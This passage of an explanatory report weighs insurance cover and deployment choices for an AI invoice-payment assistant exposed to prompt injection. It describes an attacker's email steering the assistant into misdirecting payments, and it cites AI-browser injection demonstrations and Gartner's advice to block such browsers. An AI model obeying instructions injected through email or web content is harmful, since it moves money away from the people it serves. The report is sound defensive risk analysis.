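| Claims to cover the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7% is an upper limit on actual cover because it is based on public material such as product pages rather than signed policies, which may be narrower than advertised.

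An insurance dispute over prompt injection could depend on whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", a phrase commonly used in cyber policies. The thief who emails the wholesaler never logs in. The assistant uses permissions that the wholesaler gave it, and a clerk approves the payment. An insurer could argue that all the access was authorised, and the wholesaler could reply that nobody authorised the thief to direct the assistant. Leung and colleagues treat the question as contested, but they expect cyber insurance to remain the main cover for injection claims, with specialist AI policies as a supplement. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, also considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for now.

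A stolen payment might instead fall under crime insurance, which often has terms for cases where a fraudster deceives staff, but in a prompt injection attack the fraudster deceives software first. Fenwick warns that several policies may each cover part of an AI loss while their combined exclusions leave a gap.

Exclusions are also spreading, though it is unclear how widely. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that it removes cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". According to Fenwick, it applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A misdirected payment is none of these, so changes to the wholesaler's cyber and crime policies matter more.

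Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to implementing them. Ropes & Gray says that several insurers have filed broad exclusions with regulators but say they have no current plans to use them. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer that has filed an exclusion can add it at the next renewal. Renewal is therefore another reason to review the accepted risk.

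Some insurers now provide cover only if customers disclose how they use and govern AI. If the wholesaler tells its insurer that a clerk checks every payment, and later lets software approve the routine ones, it could lose its cover. The wholesaler should describe the exact attack to its insurer and ask it to confirm in writing whether the policy would pay.

There is no claims record to show how insurers behave in practice. Leung and colleagues found no published loss data for any of the specialist AI policies. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which found little relation between the threats insurers advertise cover for and the incidents that had occurred. Insurers advertised seven products as covering model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although it had caused none of the incidents. They advertised only three as covering deepfake fraud,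 the most frequent type of recent incident.

Leung and colleagues recommend fixing the design of systems that have all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta before buying insurance. No insurance product in their sample expressly covers or excludes that combination.

### Refuse, block, limit or hurry?

David C argues that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The wholesaler's finance director should therefore refuse a version of the assistant that can edit bank details, email anyone and share one memory across all suppliers, because it relies on a tired clerk to protect $3 million. The potential loss is much smaller if the assistant can pay only established accounts and write only to known addresses, and a solvent company could reasonably accept that risk.

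The Five Eyes guidance is stricter. Suppliers' bank details are sensitive and payments are not low-risk, so a literal reading would rule out even the limited version. But it also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, and neither would be necessary if agents never did such work. The agencies also had critical infrastructure and defence in mind, where failures can do more harm than a misdirected invoice payment.

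Their advice to deploy in phases is a reasonable compromise. The assistant could start by extracting invoice numbers and amounts for a clerk to enter, then draft payments once the wholesaler has tested the software rules. The wholesaler would give it memory last, if at all. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again urged organisations to read the guidance and advised them to balance innovation with security.

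The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to an agent. The wholesaler could ask suppliers to submit invoices through a web form with separate fields for the invoice number and amount. Ordinary software could match those to purchase orders without a language model reading a stranger's email. Some suppliers would ignore the form and keep emailing invoices, but the assistant would handle fewer of them than before.

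Companies can also block one kind of product while allowing others. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, which can read and act on any website where the user is logged in, until they can manage the risks. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes Gartner's report as saying CISOs must block them all "in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, including indirect prompt injection, stolen credentials, mistaken purchases and employees using the browser to complete their security training.

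The advice is a year old, and products have changed, so a CISO should check Gartner's current position before relying on it. But Zenity's demonstrations against Claude in Chrome and Comet in August 2026 suggest the concern about injection is still justified. An AI browser on a clerk's computer could reach the bank's website, the finance system and the mailbox with the clerk's permissions. The wholesaler has good reason to block such browsers for its accounts team, whatever it decides about the payment assistant, whose tools it can restrict one by one.

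Some people see delay as the larger risk, because staff who can't use an approved tool will find their own. Surveys give this some support. Unapproved AI use was the most common type of incident in Check Point's survey, though discovering an unapproved tool doesn't mean there was a loss. Gaps in insurance strengthen the argument. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product described as covering employees' unapproved use of AI, and several that exclude it.

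The argument depends on what the staff would use instead. A clerk who pastes supplier emails into a personal chatbot may leak contract prices, but that chatbot can't draft a payment in the finance system, so refusing the company assistant replaces a risk of theft with a risk of disclosure. If the clerk would instead install an AI browser and log in to the bank with it, that browser would be more dangerous than the assistant the company refused. None of the surveys compares losses at companies that blocked AI tools with losses at companies that approved limited ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

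Fear that staff will use unapproved tools is therefore a reason to offer them something safe quickly, but not to approve the riskiest version. The wholesaler could give its clerks an assistant that summarises emails, with no memory and no access to payments, while it tests the other features.
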